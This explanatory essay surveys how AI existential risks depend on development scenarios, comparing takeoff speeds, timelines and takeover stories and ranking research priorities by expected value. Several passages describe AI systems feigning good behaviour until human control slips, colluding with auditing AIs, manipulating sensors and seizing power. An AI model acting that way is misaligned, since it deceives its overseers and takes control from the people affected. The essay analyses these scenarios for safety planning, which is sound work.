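# Ranking AI dangers by the development scenarios in which they would matter

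## How a danger can depend on the course of AI development

Some AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and how people might prevent these harms. Most accounts of how AI could cause them assume something about how AI will develop. In some, a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days. In others, one company or government gets far ahead of everyone else, or AI systems gradually take over the running of the economy over many years. These scenarios will not all happen, and researchers have to choose what to work on before they know which will.

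For a long time, the dominant story was of a single AI system that quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world, as Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). From about 2016, other writers proposed alternatives with slower progress or many AI systems of similar strength, and researchers came to disagree about which scenarios deserved attention. Someone who finds Bostrom's story unlikely may drop the work meant to address it. Whether that is sensible depends on distinctions that people often miss when they call a scenario "unlikely".

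### Threat models and enabling scenarios

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm, including what must be true for that harm to happen. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because in cybersecurity a threat model implies an attacker, and some AI harms have none.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Shah deliberately defines only vaguely, as a "powerful AI system". A risk model explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Both models have to concern the same kind of system, and Shah complained that they often did not. The older literature had a risk model for a "utility maximizer", a machine that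 always takes whatever action best serves a fixed goal and would therefore seek power, resources and its own survival. But it had no development model for such a machine. With language models, people could see how scaling them up might produce AGI, but they had no worked-out risk model.

Two well-known arguments, both covered in the *Threat Model Literature Review* by DeepMind's safety team, show the difference a development model makes. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI breaks the danger into six claims, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies their probabilities to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers found the breakdown helpful but said that without a development model, it was hard to draw concrete research questions from it. Ajeya Cotra's argument states its conditions: companies race to train powerful models, a particular method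 (general pretraining followed by human feedback on many tasks) scales far enough to automate science, and the companies take only the most obvious precautions. Under those conditions, Cotra argues, a model would learn to look well behaved while humans are in charge and to seize power once their control slips. Anyone can check these conditions against events, though the reviewers suspected that the one about the training method was too strict, since any method that yields a competent, creative planner might produce a similar threat.

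The enabling scenario of a threat model is the course of AI development it needs to be dangerous. Some threat models need only a few conditions. In Chin's pathway for weapons of mass destruction, a model has the relevant knowledge, a malicious person uses it, someone releases the weapon, and people die. Those steps are about as feasible whether AI progress is fast or slow, so a forecast of slow progress is no reason to neglect them. Other threat models stop being dangerous if a single condition fails.

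### How scenarios differ

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. The usual mechanism behind a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that builds better AI, which then does more of that research.

Other definitions of takeoff speed cause confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth, and calls it slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would bring faster growth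 than any on record. The two measures can also classify the same takeoff differently, because capabilities might rise sharply inside a laboratory well before they affect the economy.

Speed is easy to confuse with discontinuity, a large jump in capability without a matching jump in inputs such as computing power and research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that no large discontinuity will occur but explicitly makes no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time. If AI systems come to do most AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability could climb very quickly while staying in step with its inputs. Evidence that progress has been continuous is therefore not evidence that takeoff will be slow.

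Scenarios also differ in how many actors are near the front of AI development. A world is unipolar if one AI project or system dominates it, and multipolar if several have comparable power. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end in a multipolar world, since developers would license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up. At the unipolar extreme, one actor holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Nobody knows how large that lead would have to be. A project might need a big share of the world's output or computing power, because everyone else would oppose it, although several conquerors in history started with almost nothing.

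Hardware can affect the course of AI development through a compute overhang, which is computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI. Capability could rise quickly once somebody does. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a case in which enough machines to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone writes the software for the first one, so a great many systems soon follow. In the opposite case, the software comes while hardware is still expensive, and powerful systems stay rare for a time. People also use the phrase for a situation before AGI. *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes keeping a separate term for the possibility that someone finds an algorithm sufficient for AGI before training runs are as large as developers could make them.

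Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and the choice of level can shift the date by decades. In the large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. As of early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from forecasts based on computing trends were in the 2030s.

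A danger can also depend on the kind of AI being developed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) contrasts current models, which learn first from human writing and so pick up a lot about human values, with a hypothetical AI that learns from scratch by winning strategy games. Developers would probably find the game-playing AI much harder to align with the goals they intend. Another danger is reward-seeking, where a model pursues whatever its training scores highly rather than what its developers or users want. This is more plausible in a system trained by trial and error to complete long tasks than in one that only predicts text.

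These dimensions are linked, so an opinion about timelines usually comes with opinions about speed and competition. Forethought compares three futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the earliest, a leading American laboratory very probably automates it first, software improvements drive rapid gains, and a decisive strategic advantage is plausible. In the latest, China is as likely as the United States to lead, AI has long since spread through the economy, and takeoff is probably slower. One reason for the link is that if each improvement is hard to get, AGI arrives late and later gains also come slowly.

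### Seven stories of AI takeover

By 2021 there were at least seven fairly detailed stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables distinguish the seven stories. The first is speed, meaning whether capability jumps suddenly far ahead of past trends, which treats speed and discontinuity as one variable. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is what goals the systems have and how they got them. A system is outer misaligned if developers trained it towards the wrong objective, and inner misaligned if it learned a goal other than the one it was trained towards.

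The classic fast scenario is called "brain in a box". A single AI system becomes superintelligent at every human task while the rest of the world is still much like today's. Its developers may have trained it to maximise production, for example, and it now does so with no regard for what people want. Nobody has time to correct it once it is running. It starts with no factories or army, so it has to be capable enough to beat everyone from that position.

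Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" describes a failure that happens slowly. Companies deploy more and more AI systems, which learn to make things look good to the people who judge them. For example, a factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People notice, add sensors and penalise collusion, and these repairs work for years. But the systems improve until it is easier for them to control what the sensors show than to make the world good. By then, they run so much of the economy that humans cannot take it back.

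In the fast story, nobody stops the machine because events move too quickly. In a slow story, people see failures and have years to respond, so their failure to stop the machines needs another explanation. That explanation is usually competition. Firms and states keep deploying systems they have reason to distrust because they would lose too much by stopping. On the other hand, the machines in a slow story don't need to be as capable, because they already control money and infrastructure when the crisis comes.

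| Story | Sudden jump? | Who ends up in control | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | It can defeat the world from almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Yes, over months | Several systems | The key breakthrough spreads before one group can monopolise it |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many systems | Useful systems pursue easily measured goals, and people keep handing them power |
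| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many systems | Repairs hide the fault without curing it |
| Production Web | No | Many systems | Competition is strong enough to override obvious warnings |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many systems | Training yields influence-seeking systems, and a war or disaster gives them an opening |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | No | One system | A leading project turns its resources into an ever larger lead |

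Christiano wrote both parts of "What failure looks like", Andrew Critch wrote the "Flash economy" and the "Production Web", and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the last story in the table. Proof that AI progress never jumps would rule out two of the seven stories.

In August 2020, 75 of 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five explanations and "other". On average they gave 16% to a fast takeover by a single system, 18% to part 1 of "What failure looks like" and 16% to part 2, which total 49% before rounding. War and deliberate misuse together got 26%, and "other" got 25%. Some of the "other" answers were variations on the takeover stories, so the seven stories accounted for somewhat more than half of the probability.

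Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages do not show. At least one respondent gave each explanation 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of those who answered, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single fast takeover since entering the field, though some may have done so only because they came to expect another catastrophe sooner. The survey shows only what specialists believed before chatbots reached the general public, and it does not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

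*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a newer class of scenarios in which humanity loses influence through many small disruptions in the economy, culture and politics, without any sudden seizure of power. Its main examples are 2025 papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Much of the danger in these scenarios is structural risk, which is harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that no single one of them could have prevented by acting differently.

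People can also change the conditions that a danger depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for instance, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. It recommends making society resilient enough that no AI system can reach a decisive strategic advantage, which would make regaining control costly rather than impossible.

### Where a danger exists and where early work reduces it

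A "brain in a box" can occur only if AI capability jumps, whereas misaligned AI in general can occur after either a fast or a slow takeoff. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff even for this general danger, and their advice did not depend on believing that fast takeoff was likely.

One argument is that early work on a danger has more leverage in a fast takeoff, because less work will follow it. Leverage means how much a given amount of work improves the outcome if a particular scenario comes about. In a slow takeoff, researchers will at some point see what kind of AI they are dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable than work done without that knowledge. Public alarm could also bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much effort as came before, so an early contribution would add little by comparison. In a fast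 takeoff, there is no time for this later effort, and most of the work is done early. Leverage is separate from the scenario's probability, and any ranking of priorities has to combine the two. It also has to allow for transfer, the share of work aimed at one scenario that is still useful in another. For example, Forethought notes that research aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer.

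Good evidence that takeoff will be slow would rule out the "brain in a box" scenario. General misalignment would remain just as dangerous, and only one argument for working on it early would be weaker. Someone who treats the two dangers alike would mistake evidence of a slow takeoff for evidence that AI is safe.

### Unlikely, ruled out and deferred

A danger that is unlikely may still justify a good deal of work. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider one improbable, and propose taking the same attitude to AGI.

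Ruling a danger out is a much stronger step, since it requires showing that some necessary condition cannot hold. Hardly anyone can do this for AI in general, but it is more feasible for a particular model. Shah and colleagues describe tests that can show a model lacks the ability to help with a given kind of attack. Its developer then needs no safeguards against that misuse, though the result does not carry over to the next, more capable model.

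Researchers can defer work on a danger even if they think it is real and probable. Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence to future research, though they see no fundamental barrier to AI beyond human level and treat it as a serious possibility. Deferring work does require believing that there will be time for it later. Continuity offers some support for that belief, because it implies that weaker systems will come before the dangerous ones and researchers can learn from them, but it does not determine how long the gap will be. Some work cannot wait even when the danger is distant. Forethought gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which would help mainly on long timelines and would take a long time to do.

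These judgements also fail in different ways. If someone has ruled an event out, a single occurrence proves them wrong, but an event they called unlikely can happen even if their estimate was good. Deferral fails if the danger arrives before the work is ready. This can happen even if everyone predicted the date correctly, because they may have started the work too late.

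## How to rank dangers when the scenario is uncertain

A researcher who has not ruled a danger out still has to decide how much work it deserves. The standard method is to calculate an expected value. The researcher lists the scenarios and estimates how likely each one is and how much a piece of work would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it came about. Multiplying the two numbers for each scenario and adding up the results gives the value of the work. If P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and L(w, s) is the leverage of work w in that scenario, then

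value of w = P(s₁) × L(w, s₁) + P(s₂) × L(w, s₂) + …

This formula ranks pieces of work, and ranks dangers only indirectly, by the best work that anyone can do on them. A danger can therefore be likely and terrible but still rank low because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. We might set a danger aside either because its scenario is improbable or because work on it would achieve little, and evidence against one of these reasons does not rule out the other.

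### A worked example

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and slow takeoff 0.8. A unit of work aimed at fast takeoff cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if takeoff is fast. A unit aimed at slow takeoff cuts it by only 0.05 points if takeoff is slow, because many other people will be working on the problem by then. Suppose also, for now, that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other.

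Fast-takeoff work is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 points and slow-takeoff work 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so fast-takeoff work is worth more even though slow takeoff is four times as likely. The two are equal when 0.3p = 0.05(1 − p), where p is the probability of a fast takeoff, which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. A researcher should work on fast takeoff if they think its probability is above that threshold and on slow takeoff if they think it is below, so two researchers who put it at 10% and 20% should choose different work despite having similar forecasts.

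The ranking can reverse if work aimed at one scenario also helps in the other. Suppose that slow-takeoff work also cuts risk by 0.15 points in the fast case, half as much as work designed for that case. Its value rises to 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, which beats 0.06, and fast-takeoff work is then worth more only if the probability of fast takeoff is above one in four. But fast-takeoff work may also help in the slow case. If it had a quarter of the effect that targeted work has there, the two would tie at 0.07.

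For someone choosing what to do this year, the relevant leverage is how much more the work would achieve if done now rather than later. If people could do the slow-takeoff work almost as well in five years, little is lost by waiting. This is a common argument for putting short-timeline work first, since there will be time for the rest if AGI is far off. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning when it decided to defer some risks. The argument doesn't apply to work that takes many years to produce results.

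### Research for fast takeoff, strategy for every takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used this reasoning, without numbers, in 2014 when they recommended fast-takeoff research because few others would have time to contribute. (The economist Robin Hanson held the stronger view that only a sudden local explosion in AI ability would justify early work at all.) But they limited the advice to direct technical research. They argued that people choosing a strategic direction should not assume a fast takeoff, because strategic decisions may change how likely it is.

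The formula above treats the probabilities as fixed. That is roughly right for someone studying how to align a model, but wrong for someone deciding which laws to support or what kind of AI to build, because those decisions can change the probabilities. Their calculation needs another term, the change in each scenario's probability multiplied by how good or bad that scenario is. In the invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. A policy that moves one percentage point of probability from fast to slow cuts the overall risk by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, more than three times as much as the unit of fast-takeoff research. Someone who assumed takeoff was certain to be fast would give that policy no value.

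Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. They expected it to be much harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal design. That would make it the worse kind to have in a fast takeoff, and safety researchers had argued against it for that reason. Yet its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, which would lower the chance of a fast takeoff. They thought a slow takeoff looked so much better that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach. They similarly worried that talking about recursive self-improvement, though it alerts people to the danger, may also encourage someone to build a self-improving system.

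A different objection to the advice about research is that alignment may be so hard that a small, hurried field has no real chance in a fast takeoff, so extra work on that scenario would change nothing. People who argue this often picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is almost flat when there is far too little work, steep in the middle, and flat again once there is plenty. Extra work helps most on the steep part, which is where a slow takeoff might put us.

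When a reader raised the issue, Cotton-Barratt replied that it calls for only a modest adjustment. None of the arguments about how hard the problem is seemed very robust to him, so he thought it appropriate to spread one's belief over a wide range of difficulties. He thought the curve might well have that shape, but with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the total amount of work instead of adding to it.

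The scale makes a great difference. Suppose every doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by five points. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 gains five points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra year adds a hundred times as much in the small field. The curve would have to be a hundred times steeper for the large field for an extra year to help both equally. Cotton-Barratt concluded that extra work probably does more good towards the left of the curve, where little work exists, than in the middle. Someone confident of the opposite would need a very good understanding of what the problem is, and good grounds for trusting that understanding. Some researchers believe they have both, and for them the case for fast-takeoff research is weaker.

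### Which timelines to plan for

By 2026 the argument had largely moved from the speed of takeoff to its date. The case for concentrating on short timelines resembles the one for fast takeoff: fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and the risk of AI taking over is probably higher. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's January 2026 note, accept both points but think that they leave out something important. Preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. They therefore split leverage in two:

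- For work against takeover, it is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover occurs.
- For work on everything else, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, it is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance that no takeover occurs.

Each of them estimated the value of the future by guessing four probabilities for each date at which AI research might become fully automated, then multiplying the four to get a score between 0 and 1. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable one, and that a failure on any of the four counts would make such a future very unlikely.

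| If there is no AI takeover, the chance of… | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| enough people with good enough values having power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
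| those people reflecting well and striking good bargains with others | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
| Score for the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, with a 22% chance of a coup if it gets one, and China a 10% chance, with extreme concentration of power following about half the time. Together these routes come to about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table's top row. By 2045 the risk of an American coup falls to 7%, because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared, but China's chance of an advantage rises to 50%. The medium date does best because it avoids the highest level of either risk.

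On these figures, the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The 90% figure looks too high, because Taylor's four numbers for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, 2035 would be about 75% better than 2045 on Taylor's estimates, instead of 93%.

MacAskill and Taylor agree on which date is best, but MacAskill's scores are only about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill is much less optimistic that people with good enough values will have power. That gap cancels out when they compare dates, but it would matter a great deal to someone choosing between the two kinds of work, because preventing a takeover is worth much less if the future is likely to go badly anyway.

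MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different people. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on a 2035 timeline would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on a 2027 timeline to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately could make that larger cut, since skilled people will be the scarce resource if time is short. They therefore recommend that this group plan for short timelines.

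Funders should lean towards 2035 timelines. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start organisations or train staff, whereas a slower takeoff might allow a long period in which funders can buy the labour of AI researchers that humans still control. For work on futures without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour timelines as long as 2045, because a takeover is less likely then and the improvements are more likely to matter. They are unsure whether the improvements would be larger or smaller.

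They do not put much weight on the numbers. They had expected longer timelines to rank first, and concluded that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines first. The distinction between the two kinds of leverage does not depend on the estimates and is the more useful result.

Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, favors short timelines more firmly. Levin measures timelines by when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because that is what matters for planning. Those decisions will be spread over many years before and after any technical milestone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin largely adopts, gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But Greenblatt expected only about 15% of the importance of these decisions to fall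 before 2029, and 40% after 2036.

Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of how much a given amount of work achieves in that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
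| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share becomes the one with the largest. Levin applies this to someone who could take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, but the benefit would disappear after 2036. Suppose work counts in proportion to the weight of the period in which it is done. Before adjusting for leverage, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With the leverage multipliers, the scores are 90 and 63, so going straight to work is much better.

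The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Levin calls this repurposing crude and says the numbers may be totally wrong, though the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as those for smaller ones. Even with a much smaller multiplier, the degree would be the worse choice, as long as the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2. The claim that those years deserve the most attention is less robust, because it fails if the multiplier is below about 1.7.

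Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if they are short. For example, a researcher who studies today's models learns something about their successors, but a plan for the politics of 2040 may not help in 2028. If Greenblatt is right, the formula favours short-timeline work even more than Levin's table suggests. One reply was that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing to the front of the field so that they can make AI safe, which brings the danger closer for everyone. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for research than for decisions that affect how quickly AI arrives, which is the distinction Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew.

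Nesov (2025) disputes the claim that long-timeline work transfers badly. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that theoretical work that would otherwise have no practical use for decades could become useful soon, because AI systems that do research could take it over and finish it. Even a very incomplete research programme would help people direct those systems, so they could rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. A critic replied that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten, because it takes time away from work on the systems that companies are about to build. The critic also suspected that researchers already committed to long-term theory would find Nesov's argument attractive whatever its merits. Neither side measured anything, and the factor of ten is a guess.

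Toby Ord, who had recommended fast-takeoff research in 2014, spent much of 2026 warning against too much confidence in short timelines. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. Ord thinks the best short answer to when it will arrive is "we don't know", and that people should plan for the whole range instead of picking the date that suits them. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within one year or in ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan for the first case and should start building earthworks for the second.

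Considering a broad range of possible arrival dates matters because a project's value can depend on how much time is left. Ord gives the example of a European alternative to American AI, which is not worth attempting if there are two years left but might be the most important project of all if there are ten. Ord grants that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, and thinks governments still give far too little attention to the possibility of AGI arriving soon. Ord's criticism is of people already in the field who refuse to consider anything that takes more than a year or two to produce results. If a project needs five years, the chance that AI arrives first might reduce its expected value by a fifth, or even half, but that is a small loss if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

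This is compatible with Levin's figures. In Levin's table, the years before 2029 carry about 3.4 times the adjusted weight of everything after 2036. To rank higher, a project that helped only after 2036 would therefore have to be more than 3.4 times as effective as one that helped only before 2029. A project with ten times the effect would easily exceed that threshold. The two disagree about how often such projects exist, which timeline forecasts cannot settle.

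### Planning only for worlds where success is possible

Comparing expected values feels futile to some researchers because every option seems to leave humanity's chance of survival close to zero. For them, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) borrows a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing cautiously, so they should work out which cards could still win the game (their "outs") and play as though one of them will come, even if it probably won't.

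Part of this follows from the formula. If a world is lost or safe whatever anyone does, leverage there is zero and the world drops out of the sum. A researcher who became convinced that a fast takeoff was hopeless would be right to put all their effort into slow takeoff. However, the remaining worlds keep their original probabilities. If a plan can work only in a world with a 1% chance of being real, its benefits count for 1% of what they would be worth if that world were certain, and any harm it does elsewhere counts in full.

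Ladish was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued earlier in 2022 that people who reason this way soon lose track of those probabilities. They meet an unpleasant fact, decide that everyone is doomed if it is true, assume that it is false, and then do the same with the next one. Four independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have less than a 1% chance of all being true, and Yudkowsky thought that few people were keeping count. An expected-value argument could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once.

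Yudkowsky also doubted that people who planned this way would succeed. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something turns out better than anyone predicted, and people who have kept an accurate picture of their situation are ready to use it. Betting on one particular stroke of luck diverts effort from that preparation. It also tempts people into reckless schemes, since they can answer every objection by saying that the alternative is certain death.

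Ladish agreed that this is a risk and tried to distinguish two kinds of assumption. A comfortable improbability is something a person assumes because it makes their plan work. Other assumptions are about things that must go right on any path to survival, and it is legitimate to work on one of those even if the rest will probably go wrong. Someone who cannot find any outs should keep looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to one. The distinction is sound but hard to apply to one's own assumptions, because a person who has talked themselves into an assumption will usually also believe that it is unavoidable.

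Readers also objected that a card player knows the contents of the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways in which AI development might go well. Someone who sees one route and assumes it is the only one may close off others by pursuing it, for instance by antagonising people whose cooperation would have been valuable later. Ladish replied that most worlds where humanity wins are probably ones where somebody found an out and played to it, but admitted to not knowing of any outs at the time.

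A little evidence suggests that people do make the mistake Yudkowsky described. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* recounts an exercise in which three junior alignment researchers had to write a complete plan for a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, with a probability for each step, before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When it proved false, they turned to a second assumption, again at about 70%, and then a third. All nine assumptions were false. If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the odds against that would have been more than ten thousand to one.

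The sample is tiny and puzzle designers try to mislead, so the exercise doesn't show how often real research plans go wrong in this way. A later group that included more experienced people also did better. One participant solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds. The exercise is still relevant because the three researchers said they would not normally have believed the assumption. Its usefulness to the plan raised their estimate of its probability. The formula requires separate estimates of probability and leverage, and playing to your outs encourages people to let one influence the other.

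### Spreading work across scenarios

A rival approach is to judge each strategy across several plausible futures instead of betting on one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends this as a complement to forecasting. It does not require precise probabilities, and it can reveal that a popular plan works in only one of the futures. It still requires some judgement of probability, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving a future out in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

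Maximizing expected value also favors spreading some effort across scenarios, because returns diminish. In the invented example without transfer, the first unit of fast-takeoff work was worth 0.06 points and the first unit of slow-takeoff work 0.04. Suppose a second unit of fast-takeoff work would cut risk by only 0.15 points in the fast case, because the first used up the best ideas. It would then be worth 0.03 points, less than the first unit of slow-takeoff work, so slow takeoff should get the next unit of effort. A field should therefore divide its effort even if everyone in it agrees on the numbers.

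A single researcher has less reason to spread their work across scenarios, because one person's work is usually too small a part of the total to run into diminishing returns, and people do better work when they concentrate. Ord therefore recommends that the field as a whole cover every plausible timeline while individuals specialise. People well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence over ten years should not give it up just because AI might arrive first.

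Spreading effort for its own sake is harder to defend, and so is choosing whatever one would regret least. In the example with transfer, someone who did slow-takeoff work and then saw a fast takeoff would achieve 0.15 points instead of a possible 0.3. Someone who did fast-takeoff work and then saw a slow takeoff would achieve nothing, but would miss only 0.05 points. Minimizing the worst regret therefore favors fast-takeoff work, although slow-takeoff work has the higher expected value, 0.07 against 0.06. Ord counts this among the common errors in planning for AGI. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI overtook a project after years of effort, and they treat that feeling as a sign that the project was a bad choice.

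### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has observed the leverage of any of this work, because researchers cannot compare worlds where people funded a line of alignment research with worlds where they didn't, and count how many of each ended in catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord estimated hundreds of times as much work in a slow takeoff because they could easily imagine public support on the scale of that for work on climate change. Levin's multipliers come from the opinions of a funder's staff. Taylor describes most of the probabilities behind the 2035 result as "illegible guesses", made after thinking over the considerations but not calculated from them.

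The probabilities of the scenarios are not much more certain. In April, Greenblatt (2026) reported in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to just under 30%, and added that these guesses were unstable on reflection. If the first share in Levin's table also doubled from 15% to 30%, and the other shares shrank in proportion, its adjusted weight would rise from 44% to about 65%. By the start of 2029 everyone will at least know whether AI research was fully automated, but not whether a year of work before then was worth three times as much as a year of work afterwards.

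Given errors of this size, a ranking is reliable only if it would stay the same after a large change in the inputs. If leverage estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, a project that looks ten times better than its rival is probably still better. The ranking in the invented example would not hold up. Fast-takeoff work had six times the leverage of slow-takeoff work and needed more than four times to rank higher, so cutting the estimate by a third would make the two equal.

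## Fast self-improvement: the danger set aside because progress looked gradual

A ranking can also change because people come to see a scenario as much less likely. That happened to one of the field's oldest scenarios, in which a machine improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had debated this scenario, called "foom", on a blog they once shared. In August 2017, Hanson argued that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI early, but he thought it improbable and concluded that most of the worrying could wait.

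### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson compared AI with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in Hanson's view smarter too, yet people keep them largely under control. They do this mainly through law, competition, social norms and politics, and rarely by approving an organisation's actions in advance or studying its motives. A victim can sue, customers can leave, and other groups can shut a rogue out of their coalitions. These methods sometimes fail, but no organisation has yet destroyed the world. Whoever builds an organisation around AI will have good reason to keep control of it, since losing control would hurt them directly. Hanson saw little reason for everyone else to worry about its inner workings, least of all decades in advance.

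He allowed an exception for foom, a scenario in which a small team finds a big improvement in the architecture of its AI system. The better system helps the team find several more, while the rest of the world improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or making further innovations. Law and competition might not restrain it then, so safety would depend more on how the team had designed it at the start.

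In Hanson's view, worrying about foom requires believing that a team that starts small could outgrow everyone else combined, including other teams with similar AI. He thought early concern was not justified by the weaker claims that machines could soon become much smarter than people and that the whole world could start to grow and innovate much faster.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, drafted a reply that month and posted it later. Dai gave several reasons for urgency that apply even if no single system pulls ahead. Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are, however many such systems there are. Giving an AI the right values is an extra design requirement, and probably an expensive one, so if the first human-level systems lack those values, safer systems may never catch up. AI's control of the economy might grow quickly by human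 standards even if the growth is slow by the machines' standards. And once everyone can see that alignment is hard, systems that can manipulate what people believe and value may soon follow.

The point about property rights is the most damaging to Hanson's analogy. Courts and competitors can restrain a firm partly because they consist of people about as capable as the firm's staff. Hanson's argument depends on this balance lasting as long as no single AI system becomes far more capable than the others, but humans could fall behind all the systems at once.

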